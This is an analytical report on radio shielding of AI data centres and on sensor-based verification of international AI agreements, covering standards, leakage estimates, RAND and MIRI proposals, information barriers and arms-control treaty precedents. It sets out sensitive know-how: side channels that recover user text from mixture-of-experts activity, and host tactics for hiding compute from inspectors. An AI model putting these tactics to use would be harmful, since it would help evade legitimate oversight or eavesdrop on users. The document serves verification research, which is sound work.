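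The Naval Facilities Engineering Command's handbook ranks door closures as the most severe limit on shielding, followed by seams, metal that passes through the wall, and vents. A common type of shielded door has a metal edge that slides between rows of springy beryllium-copper fingers, which must touch it all the way round. Dirt, wear and bent fingers break the contact. The handbook cites an Army study in which such doors lost as much as 15 dB of shielding in four months of routine use. Bolted seams also get worse with age, because the metal touches only at microscopic high points, which oxidise. Welded seams last longer. Since opening a door breaks the shield, a TEMPEST room often has an entrance lobby with two doors and a lock or alarm to stop people opening both at once.

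Vents are a smaller problem than they seem, because a narrow metal tube lets air through while blocking radio waves whose wavelength is too long to fit inside it. A round tube with a diameter of D inches blocks waves below a cutoff frequency of 6,929/D megahertz. Well below the cutoff, a tube L inches long weakens a wave by

31.9 × L/D decibels

A typical vent is a honeycomb of such tubes, each one inch deep and a quarter of an inch wide. Each tube has a cutoff frequency of 27.7 GHz and weakens a 10 GHz wave by about 119 dB. Waves above the cutoff go straight through.

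A large air-cooled hall needs a lot of honeycomb because the handbook advises keeping the air below 1,000 feet per minute (about 5 m/s). Removing 30 megawatts of heat with outside air that warms by 15 °C takes about 1,700 m³ of air per second, so the hall would need 330 m² of honeycomb for the intake and the same area for the exhaust. Water that warms by 10 °C could remove the same heat through a pipe about 70 cm wide, with a second pipe for the return. Liquid cooling therefore makes an AI hall much easier to shield. Heat trapped by the enclosure was one reason the Signal Corps refused Bell's 131-A-1 mixer.

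Wires are harder to deal with because a single unprotected wire can pick up signals on one side of the wall and radiate them on the other. Metal pipes can do this too. The handbook calls for at least 6 inches of non-conducting pipe just outside the wall of a TEMPEST room, to stop any leaked current from flowing further. Data can cross the wall on glass fibre, which carries no current and can run through a narrow metal tube like those in the vents.

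Power has to arrive on a conductor, so each power line needs a filter. The filter's inductors impede high-frequency current and its capacitors divert it to the shield, while the 60 Hz supply passes through. Each ideal inductor-capacitor pair adds 40 dB of loss for every tenfold increase in frequency above the filter's cutoff. Three pairs that must remove 100 dB at 1 kHz need a cutoff of about 150 Hz, not far above the supply frequency.

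Installed filters often attenuate signals less than their ratings indicate. Factories test them with a standard resistance of 50 ohms on each side, but a real power supply line usually has a much lower impedance. Early Navy measurements in buildings found 20 to 30 dB less attenuation than the required 100 dB, at frequencies from 14 kHz to several megahertz.

### What the public standards require

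Several standards bear on a shielded data centre, and they measure different things:

| Standard | What it covers | Main figure |
|---|---|---|
| NSA 94-106 | Shielded rooms | 100 dB for radio waves up to 10 GHz |
| ICD 705 technical specification | Rooms for US intelligence material | No radio figure; sound rating of 45 or 50 |
| NATO SDIP-27 | Emanations of individual equipment | Eavesdropper at 1, 20 or 100 m |
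| IEEE 299 | How to test a shielded room | No pass mark |
| MIL-STD-188-125 | Protection from nuclear electromagnetic pulse | 80 dB for radio waves up to 1 GHz |
| FCC Part 15 and CISPR 32 | Radio interference from ordinary equipment | Maximum field at a stated distance |

NSA 94-106, *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), is the strictest of these standards for a building. It replaced a specification from 1964. Contractors must test magnetic fields from 1 kHz to 1 MHz, electric fields from 1 kHz to 10 MHz, and radio waves from 100 MHz to 10 GHz. Power filters must attenuate signals by at least 100 dB from 1 kHz upwards. The room must maintain its shielding performance for five years without anyone retightening its bolts.

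Where possible, technicians place the transmitter inside the room and the receiver outside, where an eavesdropper's would be. They test around every door, duct and filter, and at least once for every 180 square feet (17 m²) of surface. The worst result becomes the rating for the whole room. The idealised hall, with a 5 m ceiling, would need about 140 test positions with up to 13 measurements at each, not counting the doors and vents.

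IEEE 299 is a more general test method that civilian laboratories also use. It normally puts the transmitter outside the room and the receiver inside. The standard sets no minimum shielding level, so you can't tell how well a room "tested to IEEE 299" shields without the measured result in decibels.

#### Secure rooms that hardly block radio

Many secure government rooms have far weaker shields. US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Under the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the construction rules for these rooms, builders install radio shielding only when a certified TEMPEST specialist calls for it. The specialist considers whether the room uses electronic equipment and how much signals weaken before they reach the edge of the space the agency can inspect. A SCIF deep inside a guarded base may therefore need no shielding.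 *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US Defense Department's building criteria for such rooms, likewise bases the decision on a TEMPEST review of each project.

When a SCIF has shielding, it is often a layer of foil between sheets of drywall. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) points out that the usual designs shield the walls but not the whole floor and ceiling, and that the screws holding the outer drywall go through the foil. According to the manufacturer's data, the foil usually specified cannot provide 100 dB of shielding above 1.5 GHz even in ideal conditions.

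In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two buildings. The first met NSA 94-106. The second had ICD 705-type foil walls and several improvements, including shielded doors, power filters and protected vents, but it also had windows. Its shielding was on average at least 55 dB worse, and at some points 80 dB worse. The comparison covers only one building of each kind, tested at slightly different frequencies, and the second was only required to provide 10 to 30 dB. But the difference is so large that an inspector told that a hall is "built like a SCIF" should ask for the measurements.

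The sound rules are also weaker than they seem. They use the Sound Transmission Class (STC), which rates how well a wall blocks sounds between 125 and 4,000 Hz. At STC 45, people outside can faintly hear loud speech but not understand it. At STC 50, they can barely hear a radio at full volume, if at all. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* states that the rules are meant to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception with equipment. The rating also doesn't cover the 21.4 Hz tone of the Oak Ridge cooling tower or the 35 kHz whine of a laptop's capacitors.

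A door that blocks both sound and radio signals well is hard to make. According to In Compliance Magazine, no door on the market met both the usual SCIF sound rating and the NSA radio requirement, so builders install two doors, one behind the other.

#### Trading distance against shielding

NATO's SDIP-27 standard limits emissions from equipment. Level A is for equipment that an eavesdropper might approach to within about 1 m, Level B for 20 m and Level C for 100 m. A radio wave weakens by 26 dB between 1 and 20 m, and by another 14 dB between 20 and 100 m. If NATO based its limits only on this weakening with distance, Level C equipment could emit 40 dB more than Level A equipment.

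Under a companion zoning procedure, engineers measure how much a signal weakens between a room and the nearest place an outsider could reach, then assign the room to one of four zones. A wall that weakens the signal by 14 dB has the same effect as moving the fence from 20 to 100 m away. The procedure refines the 200-foot zone that US sites had to control in the 1950s by accounting for how well a particular building blocks signals.

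*UFC 4-010-05* also requires lockers where visitors leave their phones to be at least 10 feet (3 m) from equipment that processes unencrypted secrets. A phone has a transmitter, microphone and magnetic sensor, so it is the receiver most likely to be brought near the equipment.

#### Pulse protection and interference rules

MIL-STD-188-125 is the US military standard for protecting essential ground facilities from the radio pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can destroy electronics over a large region. The pulse contains little energy above 1 GHz, so the standard requires no shielding above that frequency. Steel shielding would still stop higher frequencies, but its openings might not. A metal duct 10 cm wide blocks only frequencies below about 1.8 GHz, so it could pass a pulse-protection test at 1 GHz and still let out ModelSpy's 5 GHz signal.

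Ordinary interference limits are designed to protect radio reception rather than to keep information secret. Above 960 MHz, FCC Part 15 allows equipment for commercial premises to produce a field of 300 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 m. CISPR 32, the international equivalent, allows about 220 microvolts per metre at the same distance between 230 MHz and 1 GHz.

Those fields are easy to detect. At 5 GHz, a simple antenna 10 m from a machine emitting at the US limit receives about 0.07 picowatts. Thermal noise in a 10 kHz band is about 32 dB weaker. In open air with no other interference and an almost perfect receiver, the carrier received 400 m from the machine could still be as strong as the noise.

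### What is still classified

The US government mainly keeps secret how strong a compromising emanation may be before it considers the equipment unsafe. NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1999), released under a freedom-of-information request, is the US test standard for equipment. Censors removed about half of its 172 pages. The requester had asked for 22 documents, got parts of two, and was told that most of the others were secret. An appeal produced three more complete documents in 2000, including the room specification.

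The emission limits for SDIP-27's three levels are also classified. An outsider can check whether a room provides 100 dB of shielding, but not whether the equipment in it needs more or less.

Jaikaran and Benson looked for current US policy in January 2026 and found no sign of uniform rules across the federal government. A 1981 policy had made each agency head responsible for TEMPEST risks, but they could not establish how far it still applied. The federal standard for encryption modules mentioned TEMPEST in its 2001 version but not in its 2019 version. The NSA's specification for shielded rooms has been available for more than two decades, although Jaikaran and Benson state that the technical specifications for controlling these risks are not public, which is true of the limits on equipment.

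Their memorandum also describes cloud computing as having built-in protection, because many machines run at once and data centres are "physically distanced and hardened". The other machines' emissions mask a small job far better than a large training run. The memorandum gives no measurements of how well data centres are shielded, and fences, guards and locked doors would make a building "hardened" in the usual sense without weakening radio waves.

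Jaikaran and Benson mention encryption as another defence. An eavesdropper who picks up the signals of encrypted data gets only the encrypted version. A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, but homomorphic encryption avoids this by calculating on the encrypted form, which takes much more computation. Homomorphic encryption might hide a job's content from an inspector while leaving the machine's power use and rhythm observable, which is close to what many hosts would want.

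The memorandum soon led to a formal request. On 4 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) published, they pose five questions:

- How large is the threat to government, companies and the public?
- How well do the government's own protections work?
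- What more could the government safely publish?
- What would it cost manufacturers to build protection into phones, computers and accessories?
- Which policies, including compulsory protection, might help?

The GAO had last reviewed the subject in 1986. It recommended that the Defense Department clarify its policies and closed the matter once the department did so, apparently without testing whether the countermeasures worked.

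Wyden and Brown write mostly about consumer devices, though they also warn that foreign rivals could use these methods to steal important technology from US companies. Their third question matters most for verification, because published limits would give inspectors and hosts a common measure of what counts as a dangerous signal. Their last question could work against inspectors, because if Congress made manufacturers build computers that emit weaker signals, and the same designs spread to servers, sensors outside a hall would pick up less.

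### The earlier experiments inside a shielded room

ModelSpy worked from up to 6 m away. For a radio wave, a shield that removes 100 dB divides that range by 100,000, leaving 60 micrometres. No antenna outside the shield can get that close to a GPU, so the range is effectively zero. If the shield's door lost 15 dB, the range would still be only a third of a millimetre.

Averaging can't make up for the loss either, because recovering 100 dB takes 10 billion repetitions. If the network ran once every 10 milliseconds, that would take more than three years.

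A foil-walled hall is a different matter. The previous section estimated that 17,000 GPUs working in step could produce a signal at 100 m that is 18 dB stronger than ModelSpy needs. With 100 dB of shielding, the signal is 82 dB too weak. The weaker building in the magazine's comparison had to provide only 10 to 30 dB, and with that the distances are:

| Shielding | Greatest distance from the centre of the hall |
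|---|---|
| 10 dB | About 250 m |
| 30 dB | About 25 m |

The hall has a radius of 17 m, so even with 30 dB of shielding, a receiver a few metres outside the wall might pick up a rhythm. These distances depend on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate, which favour the inspector.

Magnetic fields get through shielding more easily but don't go far. The pattern of AI work on a GPU's power cable lies mostly below 20 kHz. Interpolating between ETS-Lindgren's figures gives roughly 64 dB of protection at that frequency. The magnetic signal from the first section, which stood 70 dB above the noise at 10 cm, falls to the noise level at about 1.5 m without a shield and at 13 cm with 64 dB of shielding.

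At 1 kHz the shield removes only 20 dB, so the range falls from 1.5 m to about 70 cm. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz, where the shield removes even less. But most GPUs in a hall stand more than 1.5 m from the outer wall, so distance alone protects them. A host worried about magnetic sensors could keep racks and cables a few metres back from the walls instead of paying for thicker steel.

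The building's feeder cable is outside the shielded room, so the room does not shield the cable's magnetic field. In the earlier example, 10,000 GPUs training in step changed the field 10 m from such a cable by about 30 nanotesla every two seconds. A host could reduce the field by twisting the conductors together or putting them in steel pipe.

#### What comes out on the power line

Power filters would stop the 40 to 100 kHz ripple that Islam and Ren used to follow other customers' loads. Even a filter that falls 30 dB short of its rating once installed removes about 70 dB.

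A two-second load cycle puts its sidebands only half a hertz from the 60 Hz supply, so a filter can't block them without also blocking the supply. A filter with a 150 Hz cutoff would pass the sidebands from any load change slower than about 90 cycles a second, although the servers' power supplies smooth out many of the faster changes.

The filter's capacitors can't smooth the load because, on an alternating supply, they fill and empty 120 times a second and carry no energy over to the next second. In the example with 10,000 GPUs, smoothing the load would take a battery, flywheel or similar store that absorbs and releases about 2 megajoules in every two-second cycle. A drastic way to isolate a room is to have a motor outside turn a generator inside through a non-conducting shaft. This stops electrical signals from crossing, but the motor still draws more power whenever the computers do, so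 the slow rhythm remains unless the rotating parts are heavy enough to smooth it.

An inspector at the feeder cable of a shielded hall can still measure how much power the hall draws and, if the host hasn't smoothed the load, how long a training step lasts.

#### Heat and noise

Almost all the electricity that enters a hall leaves it as heat, even if the walls are metal. A host can delay the heat but would struggle to hide it. Storing one hour's heat from a 30-megawatt hall would take about 2,600 m³ of water warming by 10 °C, slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. Storing the heat from a weeks-long training run would take hundreds of pools.

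The coolers usually stand outdoors, so radio shielding would not quiet their fans. At Oak Ridge, phones recorded such fans from 914 m away. To quiet them, a host has to build walls around the coolers, choose slower fans or send the heat elsewhere. These measures are separate from radio shielding and often easier to see.

### What shielding suggests about the host

An inspector who finds a shield can infer that the host wanted to keep radio waves in or out, but there are many ordinary reasons for that. ETS-Lindgren sells the same model for medical scanners, drone testing, high-voltage laboratories and embassies as well as secure computer rooms. Hospitals shield scanners to keep outside signals from spoiling the images. In January 2023, a US Navy directive required radio countermeasures in all its new secure facilities, according to a list of references from NAVFAC Far East (2024). Another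 reason to shield power and telephone centres, and perhaps large data centres, is to protect them from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

Security teams at AI companies have a good argument of their own for shielding, because papers have described how to steal model designs from radio emissions. An agreement that invites foreign inspectors to the site would strengthen that argument.

Finding shielding at a site would prove little. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of sites hide forbidden work, and that 80% of those sites and 20% of honest ones have shielding. Among 10,000 sites, 80 of the shielded ones would be hiding forbidden work and 1,980 would be honest. A shielded site would then have about a 4% chance of hiding forbidden work, which is four times the average. That would justify a closer look but fall far short of supporting an accusation. The real share of honest AI sites with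 shielding could be higher or lower than 20%.

An inspector can learn more from a shield's details than from its presence. Wide ducts and a design limit of 1 GHz suggest protection against electromagnetic pulses. Quarter-inch honeycomb, filtered control wiring and tests up to 10 GHz suggest that the host cares about secrecy, but they don't show whose secrets are being protected or from whom. An inspector would have more reason for concern if a host shielded only one hall out of five, or added shielding after signing an agreement and couldn't explain why. Some arms-control treaties ban deliberate concealment for this reason.

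Shielding can also make inspection easier if the inspector's sensors are inside. The metal keeps out radio signals from broadcasters, mobile phones and neighbouring buildings, so the sensors pick up less noise. It also stops third parties from listening, which removes one of the host's objections to leaving the equipment running. The host would still have to trust the inspector's sensors, and the inspector would need a way to get readings out through the wall, such as a glass fibre that both sides can examine.

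If the sensors have to stay outside, the inspector needs to know how well the shield works before treating a missing signal as evidence that the computers are idle. The inspector could test this within minutes by placing a transmitter of agreed strength inside and measuring how much of its signal gets out. The host might repair a door or add honeycomb the next week, so the inspector would have to repeat the test. If the antenna suddenly stops picking up a signal after such work, the computers may still be running, especially if the cooling fans are as loud as before and the feeder cable still carries the same current.

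## Proposals to put sensors in AI data centres under an agreement

Shielding around a data hall matters much less if an inspector's sensors are inside it, but the host must consent to having them there. Two reports describe possible future agreements between rival states under which a host might consent, and both assume that a government may try hard to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, treat sensors as one of six ways to check how AI chips are used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover similar ground for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

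### Sensors as one layer of six

Baker and colleagues consider only large projects, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. The host declares what its chips did. The inspector must confirm that the declared jobs ran as described and complied with the rules, and that nobody used the chips, or a hidden data centre, for anything else.

The six layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by states. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a host would have to defeat all six to cheat.

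Inspectors can fit existing chips with sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic fields. Security features inside a chip would give inspectors more information, but researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies. If a flaw were found in four million GPUs at $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

A sensor can't show which model a job produced or which data it used. Baker and colleagues therefore combine sensors with re-running parts of jobs. The host hands over detailed records of a job, and computers trusted by both sides repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the results match. The sensors then help establish whether the declared jobs explain all the time the chips were running.

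### Accounting for every chip-hour

The simplest way to do this accounting needs only a count of the hours during which chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. Suppose a chip's peak is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and the host declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. A host who secretly reached 50% would need only about 5.6 million, and could use the other 1.4 million for a hidden run a quarter as large as the declared one.

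Real utilisation ranges from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. The inspector can guard against cheating by assuming high utilisation, but an honest host with slow software could not then account for all its computing hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such hosts technical help. The inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the power drawn, but, as described earlier, the energy per operation varies enormously.

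Their remaining option is to use physical signatures and count a chip-hour as explained only if the sensor's recording looks like the declared job, for instance in how the power draw rises and falls or how much data goes in and out. This also helps with the utilisation problem, because a trick that makes a job run faster may change its signature.

Some hours will always fail to match. At a site where 10,000 GPUs run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, a 2% mismatch equals 200 GPUs running all month. Baker and colleagues accept that off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing. That tolerance would have to shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, so in two years the same 2% could do what takes 18% of the site today.

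#### Problems with signatures

The inspector has to know what signature to expect. The inspector could run the declared job on their own copy of the hardware, but a chipmaker on the host's side could have built in a hidden function that changes the chip's behaviour. The host could instead calculate the signature from a model of the job, which the inspector would have to check.

Imitation is harder to rule out. A host might be able to run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, then use the saved hours for something else. Baker and colleagues don't know whether this is possible and list it as a research question. Gargiulo and Kulp's results don't settle it, because the four disguises they tried on one H200 were meant to make training look like inference.

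The host could also tamper with the sensors or bypass them. Tamper-evident cases and cameras would help against tampering. A hidden power cable or an unmetered backup generator is harder to notice, because every sensor would still give correct readings for its own cable. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors search for such cables and compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. If the meters total 25 megawatts but the coolers are removing 30 megawatts of heat, some equipment is drawing unmetered power.

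The number of sensors needed is a practical difficulty. The inspector may need one on every AI chip to keep errors small, which means making and installing millions of them. Putting one on each rack would take far fewer, about 2,300 for a site like Meta's with 83,000 GPUs, but the errors would be larger.

An inspector could also check a random sample of GPUs. If 5% of GPUs are doing undeclared work, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The host must not know beforehand which GPUs will be checked, or it could move the undeclared work to others. Permanent sensors on only a few GPUs would therefore achieve little. The inspector would have to fit sensors to many GPUs and choose at the last moment which ones to read.

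### Recording a signature with the code open

Scher and Thiergart doubt that an inspector could reliably classify a determined opponent's work from power draw alone. Suppose that training normally keeps chips 40% busy and inference 20%. A government could slow its training to 20% so that it looked like inference, though the training would then take twice as long.

One proposal would give inspectors temporary access to the code. The host runs its usual permitted jobs while inspectors read the software and record power draw and network traffic. The inspectors train a classifier on those recordings and then give up their access to the code. After that they look only at the measurements, and ask to see the code again if the signature changes or the host introduces a new kind of job. A host that wanted to cheat would have to imitate one particular job on its own hardware, which is a much narrower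 requirement than resembling inference in general.

Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips and check their identities | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitor the fence and gates continuously | High | Under 2 years |
| Install sensors for chip activity | High | 1–3 years |
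| Recognise training from power draw alone | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Compare with signatures recorded while the code was open | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-run parts of declared jobs | Medium | 1–5 years |

The rating for signatures now looks optimistic. Scher and Thiergart based it partly on earlier successes at classifying work, none of which involved an opponent, and they were unsure how stable a signature would be from day to day. In Kimpson's later test, a short reference recording led to many false alarms on other days, which suggests that stability is a problem. Longer references might fix much of this, but inspectors would then need the code for longer. They would also have to be sure that the chips were running the code they were reading, and Scher and Thiergart leave open how.

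Temporary access may be the hardest part to negotiate. The code might be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until what they have learned is out of date. If AI is advancing quickly, that might take months or a couple of years.

Scher and Thiergart's report also describes a method that relies much less on interpreting signals. Servers that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while servers answering text questions send and receive only text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that a group of 128 GPUs needs 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for ordinary training, and 85 kilobytes a second for inference. An agreement could cap the link between groups at about 125 kilobytes a second. They calculate that this would slow training about a hundredfold,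 even with methods that cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000. Inspectors could check the network equipment by eye and with cameras. Emanations matter here mainly because a hidden radio link between groups would get around the cap. One suggested remedy is to put each group in a metal cage.

### Declared and suspected sites

At a declared site, the host has already agreed to sensors in the racks, test runs and reference recordings. Inspectors may have far less access to a suspected site, where the host may deny that there is a data centre and may keep them outside the fence or let them in for only a few hours.

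Both reports put little weight on finding hidden sites by their signals. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the few factories that make them. They estimate that 5,000 H100 GPUs need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect 20 such sites to be able to train one model together. About 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, according to a 2023 estimate, and most data centres do no AI work. Satellites may therefore find many candidates without showing which ones do AI work. Baker and colleagues add that a determined state could put a data centre underground, under water or in a disguised building.

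Measurements at the fence could help narrow the list. By the earlier estimate for a feeder cable, 5,000 GPUs training in step would change the magnetic field by 15 nanotesla at 10 m and 0.6 nanotesla at 50 m. A magnetometer could detect the smaller change in a quiet place but probably not beside a busy road. Cooling noise might show that the site is running. Neither signal would prove that the building contains AI chips, because other machinery also needs cooling and switches large loads on and off.

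During a short visit, visual inspection is usually more useful than measurement, because the host can stop a job in the minutes before inspectors reach the racks but can't remove thousands of GPUs and their network cables in that time. A clip-on current sensor would still help inspectors find live cables that lead to rooms missing from the plans. If the inspectors already have a magnetometer at the fence, they could also check whether the load dropped sharply after they asked to come in. An innocent host might also shut down jobs, for example to keep confidential work out of sight, so a drop would only be a reason to ask questions.

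### What a detailed trace could expose

Any sensor that can tell one kind of work from another might also pick up secrets. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) gives hosts a strong example of this risk.

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE). Each layer contains a set of smaller networks, the experts, and for every token the model picks a few of them to do the work. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 such layers, each with 32 experts, of which it uses four at a time. There are 35,960 ways to pick four from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to

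log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits

and all 24 layers together up to 363 bits per token. The model uses some combinations more than others, which lowers the limit to 206 bits by Nuriyev and Kulp's estimate. The layers' choices also overlap, so the true figure is lower still. But it takes less than 18 bits to pick one token out of the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

Nuriyev and Kulp recorded which experts were active for each token in 100 million tokens of web text, then trained a neural network to reconstruct the text from those records. On new text, in passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%. Someone with an accurate record of which experts were active could therefore read most of what a user had typed.

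They did not try to get that record from a power cable or an antenna, which is the difficult part. They gave their network a complete list of the choices from every layer, and trained and tested it on the same model. When they replaced some of the choices with random ones to imitate measurement errors, accuracy fell, but some of the text was still recoverable. They cite earlier work that inferred the choices from a GPU's internal performance counters, which an outside sensor can't read.

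An agreement could make the job easier, though. Operators often spread the experts over several GPUs. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if each expert has its own GPU, an observer only has to notice which GPUs are active. An inspector's coils on every power cable would record that. A busy service would give some protection by processing many tokens together. With 256 tokens at once, each of the 32 experts handles 32 on average, so nearly all of them are active all the time and the pattern reveals little about any one user. A lightly used system, such as one shared by a few intelligence analysts, would be more exposed.

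This weakens one of Scher and Thiergart's arguments. They expect a model answering questions about sports to give almost the same signature as one answering questions about cybersecurity, so the host could let inspectors record harmless questions and keep the sensitive ones private. The signatures are probably that similar in a rack's average power draw, but they may not be in a fast recording of each GPU. Recordings could also reveal the model's design, since Maia and colleagues recovered designs from a similar sensor. Trained parameters are safer for now, because the Kraken attack on them is not yet practical from a distance.

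### Protecting the host's secrets

One way to keep sensors from revealing too much is to have them sample more slowly. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well at much lower sampling rates, but the lowest rate they tried was close to the rate that revealed model designs, so a careful host would still worry.

One reading a second would be much safer, because a GPU can work through every layer of a model many times between readings. Gargiulo and Kulp describe tests by Rahman and Tajdari that used readings at this rate, in windows of 15 to 60 seconds. Accuracy averaged 98.2% over 20 kinds of disguised training, but was only 42.6% on the hardest. The readings came from the GPU's own instruments and covered temperature, clock speed and data traffic as well as power. An outside sensor that measures only current would probably be less accurate at that rate, but neither study includes such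 a test.

The agreement can also limit what data leaves the building. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensors off the internet and having inspectors read the logs on site while the host watches. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected nuclear facilities this way, but these reports mention no trial of the procedure with AI sensors. Inspectors could still read the recordings, though they could not take them away.

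An information barrier goes further. This sealed device takes the detailed measurement, compares it with a stored reference and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch. The reference recordings also stay inside the device.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if someone has tampered with the device. One answer every five seconds from each of 10,000 GPUs totals 21.6 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying a 125-gigabyte model would take about 16 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a fraction of a second. If the whole site gave only one answer a day, leaking the same key would take more than eight months, and the host could change the key many times in that period.

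The host would worry that the barrier records too much, and the inspector would worry that it always reports compliance. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, openly published designs that both sides use and have examined, with the host taking some devices apart at random. Sampling protects the inspector better than the host. A large violation involves many GPUs, so a small sample is likely to find it, but a spy may need only one altered sensor beside the most valuable model. If the host dismantles a tenth of the devices, it has a one in ten chance of finding that sensor. The host may prefer to build the devices itself while the inspector watches, or to let the inspector choose from a large batch that both sides have stored under seal.

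False alarms reduce confidentiality as well as taking up time. If the light turns red, the inspector will want to investigate further, which under Scher and Thiergart's scheme means looking at the code again. An earlier calculation gave ten false alarms a day for a site with 10,000 GPUs, even with a very good detector on each. A host would be very unlikely to agree to ten code reviews a day, so the barrier would have to combine readings from many GPUs before showing a result.

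Neither report describes a working information barrier for AI chips. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to develop or identify suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, among other things, and expect hosts to be able to get around technical methods until there is much more progress. Gargiulo and Kulp published all their recordings, which is good for research, but their classifier's accuracy came from full access to the signal. A fair test would put a barrier in front of the same classifier, then ask one team to run training undetected and another to extract secrets through the barrier.

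### What missile treaties banned

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to check each other's compliance without revealing everything. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, relied on "national technical means", such as satellites. Under Article XII, neither side could interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment that impeded them. The article exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. A joint commission dealt with disputes, including cases of unintended interference. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

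The 1991 START I treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, had a stricter rule about signals. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its engineers, and the other side can listen in. The treaty banned "any practice that denies full access to telemetric information", with limited exceptions, according to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Each side also had to hand over its recordings of every test flight.

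The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the exceptions allowed a country to encrypt telemetry only from retired types of missile, and from one current type on at most two flights a year. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Data on the rocket stages and on the mechanism that releases the warheads had to stay unencrypted, because they helped the other side work out how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released.

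The rule did not require particular measurements, so a country could in theory have flown a missile with few instruments. The negotiators partly addressed this by requiring each side to supply the missile's acceleration for every flight, from engineering estimates if necessary. START I expired in December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Its successor, New START, had a weaker rule. Treaty text published by the US Department of Defense bans encryption and other denial of access only for launches that a country intends to consider for telemetry exchange.

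### Could a treaty limit shielding?

The ABM Treaty's wording would be a poor model for data centres, because an inspector would have to show that concealment was deliberate, and a host has many lawful reasons to shield a hall (see the previous section). The exemption for current practices would also benefit a host that shielded every hall before signing.

A total ban on shielding would also be unreasonable, because the proposals depend on some shielding. Scher and Thiergart want metal cages around groups of servers, and Baker and colleagues expect that the trusted computers used to re-run a host's jobs may need a large cage.

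START I is more useful because it banned practices whatever their purpose and drew the line by what a signal revealed. A similar line is possible in a data centre. Slow changes in power show how much the machines are doing, and sometimes what kind of work. Radio emissions and fast changes in current are more likely to expose designs and text. A rule could keep the slow signals open and let the host block the rest:

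| Missile tests under START I | A possible rule for data centres |
|---|---|
| Data on stages and warhead release stay open | Total power and its slow changes stay measurable |
| Some front-section data may be encrypted | Radio shielding and filters for fast signals are allowed |
| One current type may be encrypted, on two flights a year | A few declared halls may stay closed |
| 30 days' notice before the first encrypted flight of that type | Notice before changes to shields, filters or batteries |
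| Recordings handed over within 50 days | Sensor logs kept for inspectors to read on site |

Power smoothing is the hardest part to fit into such a rule. If a battery does the smoothing, an inspector can avoid its effect by measuring on the computers' side of it, but this doesn't work if software does the smoothing. The agreement could require the host to declare such software and switch it off for a few minutes on request, if the grid operator can tolerate the swings in power demand.

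The closed halls would need a power limit, which can be enforced with a meter outside the shield without recording any detail. If a GPU and its supporting equipment draw 1.2 kilowatts, a 500-kilowatt hall can run about 420 GPUs. At the speed and 40% utilisation used earlier, they could do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, half as many as the declared training run in that example. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, the negotiators would have to divide the power limit by 1.6 every year to keep the hall's capacity constant.
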